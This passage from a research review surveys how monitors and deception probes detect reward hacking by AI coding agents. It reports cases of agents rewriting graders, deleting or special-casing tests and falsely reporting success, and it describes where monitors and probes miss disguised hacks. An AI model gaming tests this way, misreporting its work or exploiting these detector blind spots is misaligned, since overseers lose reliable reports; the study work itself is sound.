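| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% | 0.805 | 0.871 |

The first four monitors are 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE. Most of the drop comes from missed hacks, since recall falls by 25 to 28 points. The MALT and TRACE transcripts most resemble a coding agent's work, so the headline figure of 0.962 is too optimistic for this purpose.

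The true gap could be wider, because Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. This removed 153 examples, all from MALT, and more than a quarter of the examples drawn from it. But length may not cause the gap, because the two groups of sources also differ in their tasks, types of hack and labelling methods. The MALT examples in this test also include runs in which the model had instructions to sabotage its task, which METR scored separately from reward hacking.

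Results by type of hack also support the idea that tampering is easy to see. The four stronger monitors in the table classified 98% to 100% of the "reward tampering" examples correctly. That category has 334 examples, exactly as many as the benchmark takes from Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which the model can rewrite the checker so that it always passes. Rewriting the checker is very similar to changing the leap-day test's expected value, but the setting is much simpler. The same monitors scored between 79% and 92% on "evaluation gaming", which includes modified tests and hard-coded answers in more varied tasks.

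### How much the reasoning adds

If the evidence is in the commands and files, a monitor should work almost as well without seeing the written reasoning. METR found this for reward hacking, although few of its hacked runs had visible reasoning. Hiding the reasoning did make deliberate underperformance harder to detect. METR suggests the results differ because a hack has to appear in the agent's output, whereas an agent can underperform without leaving any visible sign.

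Quan and colleagues repeated the test with three monitors. Removing the reasoning lowered Qwen Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 examples and left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set. The experiment doesn't explain the improvement. The extra text may have distracted the small model, or the model may have accepted the agent's justifications uncritically.

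In the reverse experiment, the monitors saw only the reasoning and achieved AUROCs of 0.645 for Qwen Flash, 0.588 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.655 for Qwen3.5-4B. These low scores suggest that reasoning is a poor substitute for the actions, but they don't show that it is uninformative where it exists, because a monitor would have nothing to read in an example with no marked reasoning. The experiment also doesn't test whether reasoning stays informative as models change.

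Together, these results support using action monitors to detect this kind of misconduct. Seeing the agent's reasoning helps a capable monitor somewhat, but most of the signal remains without it. When a model's reasoning is hidden, a developer who can see its tool calls can still detect many hacks.

### Subtle hacks in long runs

Unlike MALT, whose hacks agents happened to commit, TRACE contains hacks designed to be hard to spot. It comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) and is unrelated to the HACKTRACE dataset of Jiang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic coding sessions in which the hack emerges gradually, as well as benign sessions that take some thought to recognise as benign. Three software engineers checked the sessions and kept about 81% of them. The final set has 268 hacked and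 249 benign transcripts, averaging 26 messages each.

In one of these sessions, the agent manipulates how a program handles interruptions, and an overly trusting user accepts the work. The user's satisfaction could easily mislead a monitor that treats it as evidence of good work.

The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it saw several together. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hacked and benign transcripts, so these percentages aren't the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the set is split fairly evenly between the two.

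GPT-5.2's 45% probably reflects more than the difficulty of the transcripts. In RH-Detect, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 82.5% of the MALT and TRACE examples correctly, which would require getting about two thirds of TRACE right even with a perfect score on MALT. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but a cheaper model's success suggests that the prompt or the scoring method also affected GPT-5.2's result.

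The improvement from comparing transcripts is more informative, because the same model did both tasks. Deshpande and colleagues gave it groups of five or ten transcripts and varied the share that were benign. It performed better when more of the group was benign, because those runs gave it examples of normal work. The contrast may be sharpest when every run attempts the same task. If nine agents fix the leap-year arithmetic and the tenth writes a much shorter patch that mentions one particular date, the tenth stands out. A developer has multiple runs of the same task during reinforcement learning, but an individual user usually doesn't.

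Stein, Brown and colleagues argue in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures are visible only across several transcripts, so a judge that reads transcripts one at a time will miss those failures however capable it is.

The models in TRACE were also worse at detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks recognisable from the form of the code. For example, a file comparison shows when a test has been removed, but recognising that a solution passes a performance check without making the program usefully faster requires an understanding of what the user wanted.

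HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is a harder test because the monitor must identify the exact commands that carry out the hack. In the leap-day example, it would have to give the number of the command that deletes the test. The benchmark contains 169 runs by agents doing machine-learning research, all of which include a hack. The median transcript is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack.

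Agents committed the hacks in 41 of these runs on their own. For the other 128, a model, GLM-5.2, inserted hacking commands into real runs and adjusted any later output those commands would have changed. Two other models checked the edits, and people settled disagreements between the models. Inserting hacks gives the benchmark reliable labels and a wide range of hacking methods, but an inserted command may fit its surroundings less naturally than one the agent chose.

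| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 69% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 58% | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 38% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 33% | 32% |

Precision here is the share of the commands the monitor named that belong to the hack, and recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor named. Li and colleagues compute both for each run, then average across runs. GLM-5.2, which wrote the inserted hacks, did worst at finding them.

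A monitor with an F1 of 65% at identifying hacking commands could still be much better at flagging runs that contain a hack. If a run has one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with a harmless one, its F1 for that run is 67%, but a reviewer would still find the hack immediately. However, every run contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an agent that hadn't hacked.

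### The false-alarm objection

A monitor with excellent recall is still impractical if it flags too many innocent runs. Hall and Thompson's pilot study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), examined this problem by repeating METR's test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking while flagging 5% of innocent runs.

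In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. It noticed that its code shared a software library with the grader, so it changed the scoring function to give every submission full marks. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept everything.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 catches about 98% of hacks but raises 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of its flags are correct. That share falls as agents become more honest and hack less often, as the earlier calculation with 2% of transcripts hacked showed.

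METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. In a collection the size of MALT, with nearly all runs innocent, they would still have to read about 540 transcripts flagged by mistake. A company with millions of sessions would need a far lower rate. METR's monitors are also hard to adjust, because most rarely give scores between 0 and 10. If many innocent runs receive a 10, no threshold can separate them from the hacks that also receive a 10.

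Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible option where it's very important to catch nearly every case. They consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can tolerate false alarms because an analyst can subtract the number expected:

hacked share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

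Suppose 2% of transcripts are hacked, and a monitor has 87% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It will flag 6.64% of all transcripts, and the formula correctly gives (0.0664 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05) = 0.02. But an analyst who assumed a false positive rate of 4% would get 3.2%, and one who assumed 6% would get 0.8%. When hacking is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can cause a large error in the estimate. Analysts therefore need to measure the rate on innocent transcripts similar to those they are studying, and MALT's checked runs may not resemble a company's daily traffic.

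### Ways to cut the false alarms

Defenders of transcript monitoring answer this objection by proposing better monitors, a second review of flagged runs, and fixed rules for known hacks.

Stronger models score higher on HackBench. Claude Opus 5 scores 65%, compared with 52% for Opus 4.8, and Muse Wonder scores 61%, compared with 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only two points higher than GPT-5.5. Precision rises along with recall in the first two pairs, so the stronger models aren't just flagging more commands.

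The rise from METR's 87% to about 98% is weaker evidence for this reply. Both figures appear to come from GPT-5, so a newer model can't explain the difference. The choice of transcripts might, since METR published only 7,179 of its runs.

Some of the strongest models may also refuse to label transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused when Hall and Thompson tried them with METR's prompt. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, and Li and colleagues did get results from Opus 5 on their own task.

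Strong monitors can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson recount METR's investigation of a hack involving AI agents. The target was Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. Its investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A monitor that does this might accept an agent's explanation for removing a test even when the log contradicts it.

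Another option is to train a monitor for the task, but the results so far are uneven. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on all but one of their six sources and tested it on the one left out. AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.937 on MALT and from 0.716 to 0.742 on TRACE, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the short tasks of School of Reward Hacks. A trained monitor may therefore do worse than the original model on tasks unlike those in its training data.

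With two stages of review, the best monitor doesn't have to read every transcript. If 200 of 10,000 transcripts are hacked, a first monitor with 87% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 174 hacked runs and 490 clean ones. If a stronger reviewer then confirmed 95% of those hacks and cleared 90% of the clean runs, about 165 hacks and 49 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 26% to 77%, while overall recall would fall only from 87% to 83%. The stronger reviewer would read fewer than 7% of the transcripts.

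This example assumes that the second reviewer doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If a run looks suspicious because the agent edited a test at the user's request, two similar models might both misread it. A reviewer who sees several transcripts side by side, as in TRACE, may be more likely to recognise normal behaviour.

The first monitor can also shorten the second review by passing on only the suspicious passages. When Qwen Flash extracted these passages and then judged them alone, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.977 on the full transcript. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the passages for Qwen Flash, the score dropped to 0.879, since even a good reviewer can't judge evidence that the first model left out.

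*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training a model for office work, counts a hack as confirmed in the final decision only if a specific action can be causally linked to manipulation of the evaluation. Cases with missing evidence stay open for a person to examine. Under this standard, the command that deletes the leap-day test would count as evidence, but a general impression that the agent behaved suspiciously would not.

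Fixed rules can catch the most familiar hacks with few false alarms. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how PaperBench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research papers, checks the logs for forbidden web addresses. A run with a match goes to review and may be disqualified. The file comparison that exposes a deleted test is another such rule.

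Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. Agents training for *Occamy-1.0* could find answers in grading files that appeared in their workspace too early. The developers now add those files only after the agent's process has ended. Making tests read-only prevents agents from deleting them, but agents can still write code that special-cases the tests.

All of these measures work best on hacks that somebody has already thought of or that the first monitor flags. The slowed-clock hack in METR's example changed no test file, and o4-mini gave the run a 0, so a second reviewer who sees only flagged runs would never have received it. Catching such cases requires a better first monitor, random checks of unflagged runs, or a detector that makes different mistakes from the first monitor.

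## The case that deception probes have not been shown to detect deception

Sceptics accept that deception probes can separate lies from honest answers in many collections of examples. They doubt that the probes are responding to deception, and they doubt that researchers have the examples needed to find out. This matters for test manipulation because a probe could complement a transcript monitor. A probe reads activations, so it should make different mistakes from the monitor, and a general signal for lying would cover hacks that nobody had thought of.

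### The result in dispute

Later work has tried to repeat or explain the result in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The researchers trained their main probe, a logistic regression, on simple factual statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Each statement appears twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same reply both times, so the model never chooses what to say. The probe learns to predict from the activations at each token which instruction the model was given.

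The probe ignores the last five tokens of the reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this cuts the statement off before it becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the". The probe therefore has to use the state the instruction puts the model in. Its label records which instruction the model received, and the design relies on a similar state recurring when a model deceives someone without such an instruction.

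Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on staged deception. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the published recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the innocent texts, whereas the published method averages the scores within each text first. When they set the threshold by the published method, recall fell to 73.2%. The AUROC figures of 0.96 to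 0.999 don't depend on a threshold, so the correction doesn't change them.

### What later tests found

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for lying. In many of its settings, existing detectors had a balanced accuracy close to that of guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

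*Beyond Liars' Bench* reports results for new probes in four of these settings, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives each probe's AUROC at two layers, about a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model.

| Setting | The lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained within the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
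| Gender Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also benefited from a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, their results show that the activations in each setting contain something that separates the lies from the honest answers, and that a probe trained elsewhere often misses it. At an AUROC of 0.13, the probe gives the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie in 87% of pairs.

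Natarajan and colleagues found a similar spread when they trained the original design on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. AUROCs ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. The lowest came from part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe classifies truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

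Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive and that there are several kinds of such intent. A sceptic could instead conclude from the same results that a probe's output depends mostly on the wording of the two instructions.

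Lies that models were trained to tell are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. Their version of the original probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. A probe they trained at the added question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The original probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still separated lies from honest answers to some extent, but its threshold was no longer suitable. A language model that read the reasoning did better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only the runs in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

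### Three doubts about the examples

Either poor probes or poor labels could explain these failures. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in November 2025 that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. Without such examples, a probe's score, good or bad, is weak evidence of whether it detects deception. Smith and colleagues raise three doubts, all of which apply to the agent that deletes the leap-day test and reports that all tests pass.

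The deception may be a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and only this third kind of deception is strategic. A coding agent could resemble the dog if its training rewarded runs that ended with passing tests and a confident summary. It would then usually end its reports with "All tests pass" without considering what the user will conclude.

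Smith and colleagues recommend testing such explanations by changing what the model believes about its situation and watching how it behaves. Researchers could tell the leap-day agent in half of its runs that the user will compare the old and new test files. If the agent admits the deletion only when it expects the user to look, it has adjusted its report to its audience. If it writes "All tests pass" either way, it looks more like the dog. The announcement might simply remind the agent to be honest, though, which would confound the result.

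The model may also be playing a part, like an actor who says something false on stage without trying to fool the audience. In another MASK scene, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all documents were secure, but added narration about its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may also be acting in the trading-bot scene, which gives it a character called Alpha and an elaborate setting.

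Following instructions can also produce an answer that counts as a lie without being deceptive. An early version of one *Liars' Bench* setting combined a question about viruses with a statement that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter is a lie under the benchmark's rule, but it is hardly deceptive when the model immediately explains it.

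A coding agent fixing a date function for a real user has less reason to play a role. Role-play is harder to rule out when researchers build the task. If a prompt describes an engineer who will lose their job unless the tests pass by midnight, the agent may treat the scene as a puzzle and the user as a fictional character. Its report would be just as false, but it might not be an attempt to deceive a real person.

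Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. When told to stop role-playing, it usually didn't return to its real identity, though it did when the prompt had been "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that telling the model it was Qwen had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere. In the leap-day example, a note in the repository might describe the test as obsolete. An agent that believes the note can delete the test and report that all tests pass without knowingly misleading anyone. A researcher who inferred the agent's belief from a run without the note would wrongly label the report a lie.

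### What a recorded deletion settles

A chatbot's lie usually consists only of words, but the log of the leap-day agent also records that it deleted a test. Smith and colleagues discuss five ways to address their doubts, and the log helps with some of them.

Researchers can set intent aside and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this target partly to avoid these doubts. If an agent claims that all ten tests pass but the log shows a failure, the log is evidence that the agent knew its claim was false. The agent may still have misread the log, though, and a literally true "All tests pass" falls outside the target.

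Labels can also come from the agent's written reasoning. If an agent writes that it will remove the test and keep quiet about it, few people would dispute the intent. But labeling by such remarks counts every agent that deceives without writing one as honest, so a detector that only picks up the remarks gets a perfect score. Researchers can find the silent cases too by using logged deletions, which establish what the agent did and what it told the user, but not why it did so.

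The log helps much less when researchers fine-tune a belief or a lie into a model. If a model were trained to delete failing tests and announce success, its logs would show the deletions, but it might have learned only that sequence of actions. Evidence of belief has to come from situations outside the training. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms. In 78% of cases on new tasks of this kind, their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the gender they had been trained to believe.

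A recorded deletion is most useful for studying deception that arises by itself. Smith and colleagues consider an action that contradicts a stated belief the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, and they point out that models take no such actions in pure conversation. Coding agents do, but Smith and colleagues still think that models that modify tests to pass them during training are probably showing reflexive deception. A file change can prove that the report was false, but it can't show whether a reflex or a plan produced it.

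The remaining option is to train on simple lies and hope that the probe generalises. Researchers can test this by training a probe on instructed lies, running it on transcripts with a logged deletion and a false report, and counting how many it flags. A good result would show that the probe works on concealed test manipulation, whatever causes it. Smith and colleagues regard a well-specified behaviour like this as a useful target in its own right, but they would still want separate evidence before trusting the probe with a model that schemes deliberately.

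### One probe, two meanings

Even with perfect labels, it can be unclear what a probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a small game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. Each trial has two labels, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes. The scores in this example are invented.

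| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in the two ally rows, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained on those rows is therefore the same whichever column supplies the labels, and the training data can't show which of the two it measures.

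In the two rival rows, the bit and the prescribed answer have opposite values. The row where the bit is 1 scores 0.2, and the row where the prescribed answer is 1 scores 0.8. A probe should give the higher score to the row where the value it detects is 1, so the AUROC is 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer.

The two always add up to one, however many rival trials there are. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose true bit is 0. Then:

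AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

Switching to the prescribed answer swaps the two groups:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

Either one score is higher or the two tie, so these probabilities sum to 1. A probe that scores 0.3 for truth on the rival trials therefore scores 0.7 for the prescribed answer. A truth score far below 0.5 doesn't prove that the model has hidden or lost the truth, because a probe that tracks the prescribed answer would give the same result.

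The same ambiguity can arise with coding agents. Suppose the bit stands for whether the leap-day test passes. Honest agents report the actual result, so the result and the report always match in their transcripts. A probe trained only on those transcripts might track either the result or the report the agent is about to write. If another agent sees the test fail but reports a pass, a probe that tracks the report may score the test as passed.

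Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered every evaluated rival trial falsely. At the model's final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit was still recoverable from the activations.

This repair has several limits:

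- The mixed probe trained on about 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the two labels.
- It needs labelled examples of the model deceiving, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has caught.
- The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version the model had to work the bit out by comparing two quantities. Mixed probes reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of two models, but those models lied to rivals in only 55% and 64% of trials.
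- Being able to read the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. Pushing the trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

The experiment also doesn't show that aliasing caused the low scores on *Liars' Bench* or MASK. Some of Jayabahu's ally probes scored well above 0.5 on rival trials, including two at 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A researcher couldn't have used their results on honest examples to decide which of the two to trust.

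### Instructions and obedience

The probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used both honest and deceptive instructions, so they don't have exactly this flaw. They have a related one, because "the instruction was deceptive" can stand in for "the model lied". Suppose that half of the trials carry each instruction, and that the model lies at rate d(honest) under one and d(deceptive) under the other. In situations that call for a lie, Jayabahu calculates how often the two labels agree:

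agreement = ½[(1 − d(honest)) + d(deceptive)]

If the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% of the time under the deceptive one, the instruction matches the model's behaviour in 94% of trials. A probe that recognised only the instruction could therefore appear to detect lies with 94% accuracy. Jayabahu checked for this by inserting replies that made no claim about the bit, and so contained no lie. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

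von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the original probes themselves for this weakness. They had models play fifteen characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected truthful answers to the same questions from the ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, the main probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But each kind of answer came with its own system prompt, which gave the probe an easy clue. When the researchers placed both answers under the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. A second probe from the same 2025 work, trained on role-play scenes, held up better, falling from 0.941 to 0.819.

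Another of their tests sets truth against obedience. A prompt asks for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The two replies are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which follows the format but is wrong. The main probe's AUROC for truth was 0.170, so it usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. Nearly all the earlier probes failed in the same way.

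A probe that tracks obedience instead of honesty could make serious errors on coding agents. If a user tells an agent to make the tests pass at any cost, deleting the leap-day test obeys the instruction, so the probe might score that run as honest even if the agent concealed the deletion. It might also flag an agent that ignored an instruction and openly said so.

Better training data fixed much of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled the replies by whether they were correct. The resulting linear probe scored 0.980 on the original character test and 0.976 with the prompt held fixed. It also passed the obedience test perfectly, as expected, because they had designed the training data to separate correctness from obedience. Probes may still rely on other correlations. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did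 you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers were given under the character's prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can harm a user whichever character the model is playing. A probe that passes their tests detects statements that contradict the assistant's usual beliefs, but whether those statements are deceptive when the model is playing a role still depends on how deception is defined.

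### Using a probe before knowing what it measures

People who build probes can accept much of this criticism and still want to use them. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope from a weak one. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a certain goal. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour.

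Sorting transcripts for review requires only that the weak hope be true. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs contain concealed test manipulation, and a mediocre probe catches 40% of them with a 5% false positive rate. It flags 80 of the manipulated runs and 490 others. About 14% of the flagged runs are manipulated, seven times the share in a random sample. A reviewer can then find the deleted test in the log and compare it with the agent's report, without knowing what the probe measures.

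Hollinsworth and colleagues also respond to the sceptics by training larger probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources. These probes outperformed monitors that read only the actions at spotting sabotage by agents, but the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task, so the sabotage was staged too. To address the objection that probes only pick up what the text already shows, they took eight models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so the wording alone doesn't show whether it is a lie. On five of the eight models, the probes distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997.

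Two results from that experiment support the sceptics. First, researchers could ask the model about its answer and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", which worked about as well as the probe (median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). Second, one model had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but to behave normally with free users. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to a free user, may in a sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was working properly but still missed the goal because the model's beliefs depended on context.

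Natarajan and colleagues propose training probes for particular threats instead of a universal detector. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and evasion. On artificial examples, the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds. For coding agents, the obvious choice would be a pair of instructions about admitting or hiding a failed test, but Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on conversations and don't know whether the approach carries over to agents.

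Even a probe used only to sort transcripts has to rank manipulated runs above innocent ones more often than not. The general probe had an AUROC of 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge, and a probe that performed like that here would send reviewers mainly to honest runs. A developer therefore has to test the probe first on known cases of concealed manipulation, such as runs where the logs show a deletion and the agent's report is false. Each flagged run that a reviewer checks adds another labelled example. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged runs to learn what the probe misses.

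## Whether detectors flag the manipulation or the misleading report

If a detector flags the agent that deleted the leap-day test and reported that all tests pass, the detector may be responding to the deletion, the report, or both.

The table shows which cases each detector should flag, given its training or instructions and what it reads.

| Detector | Deletion, admitted | Deletion, hidden | No deletion, false claim of a fix |
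|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking probe | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Deception probe | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| Action monitor asked about cheating | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Chain-of-thought monitor asked about cheating | Flag if the reasoning mentions the hack | Flag if the reasoning mentions the hack | No flag |
| Report-only judge | Flag | No flag if the report sounds normal | No flag if the report sounds normal |

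Researchers have good evidence that monitors and reward-hacking probes flag test manipulation. The evidence on whether detectors flag false reports is mixed, and most of it comes from other kinds of task. Very little of it covers deception probes on manipulated tests.

The evidence on reward-hacking probes covers only the manipulation itself, because the agents that Jiang and colleagues monitored wrote no report to a user. If such a probe were also applied to a final report, the words "I removed the failing test" might raise its score, and an honest report would then score higher than one that hid the removal.

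### What monitors flag when they read the record

On Ghosh's impossible tasks, three Claude models cheated in 55 of the runs used to compare detectors, each time by special-casing the code. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, both when it read the full record and when it read only the final report. Fixed rules that checked the log, the changed files and the network traffic caught 27 of the 55.

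The judge could detect the manipulation from the final report alone because the agents disclosed it. When prompted for a report on "what you changed, why, and anything they should know", the agent mentioned its special case in all 55 runs. These are all cases of disclosed manipulation, so they can't show whether the judge would catch a hack followed by a misleading report.

The agents disclosed much less before that request. Sonnet and Opus didn't mention the special case in any of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text. So the same run can end with a full confession or no disclosure, depending on whether anyone asks. The experiment didn't measure how the agents respond when a user asks only whether the tests pass, and that answer might differ from both.

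Ghosh also scripted 160 runs to test the judge on better-hidden hacks. Some scripts concealed the expected answer behind a hash or an encoding, and one replaced the test file with a link to another file. The judge flagged all 140 hacks and none of the 20 decoys. This is good evidence that it can detect disguised code, although the disguises came from a script and the test didn't include disguised reports.

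A smaller pilot is a rare case in which one detector caught the manipulation and another caught the misleading reports. Ghosh applied the judge and a set of rules to 40 runs. The rules compare an agent's claims with signed test results. One agent special-cased its code. The judge flagged that run on every reading, and the rules missed it. In five other runs, the agent's first command wrote both the code and a report saying that the tests passed, before it had run any tests. The tests then failed. The judge flagged none of these five reports. After Ghosh fixed two faults in the rules, they flagged all five.

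All five agents corrected their reports before finishing, so a judge looking for cheating had a good reason to ignore the early versions. The pilot still shows that a monitor can reliably detect hacks but not check every claim an agent makes.

### Separating a hack from an honest failure

A monitor must also avoid treating every inflated result as a hack. Kezendirane (2026) studied this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* with an agent that matches orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score dishonestly by dropping difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

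Two scripted runs show that an agent's report can be a poor indicator of whether it manipulated its score. In both, the visible score is 100% and the true progress is 50%. The first agent records all six orders, gets three wrong and marks everything complete, so its report overstates its accuracy even though it manipulated nothing. The second finishes three orders and manipulates the score by removing the other three from its list, but its report is literally true. A detector that checks only for false statements would flag the first agent and miss the second.

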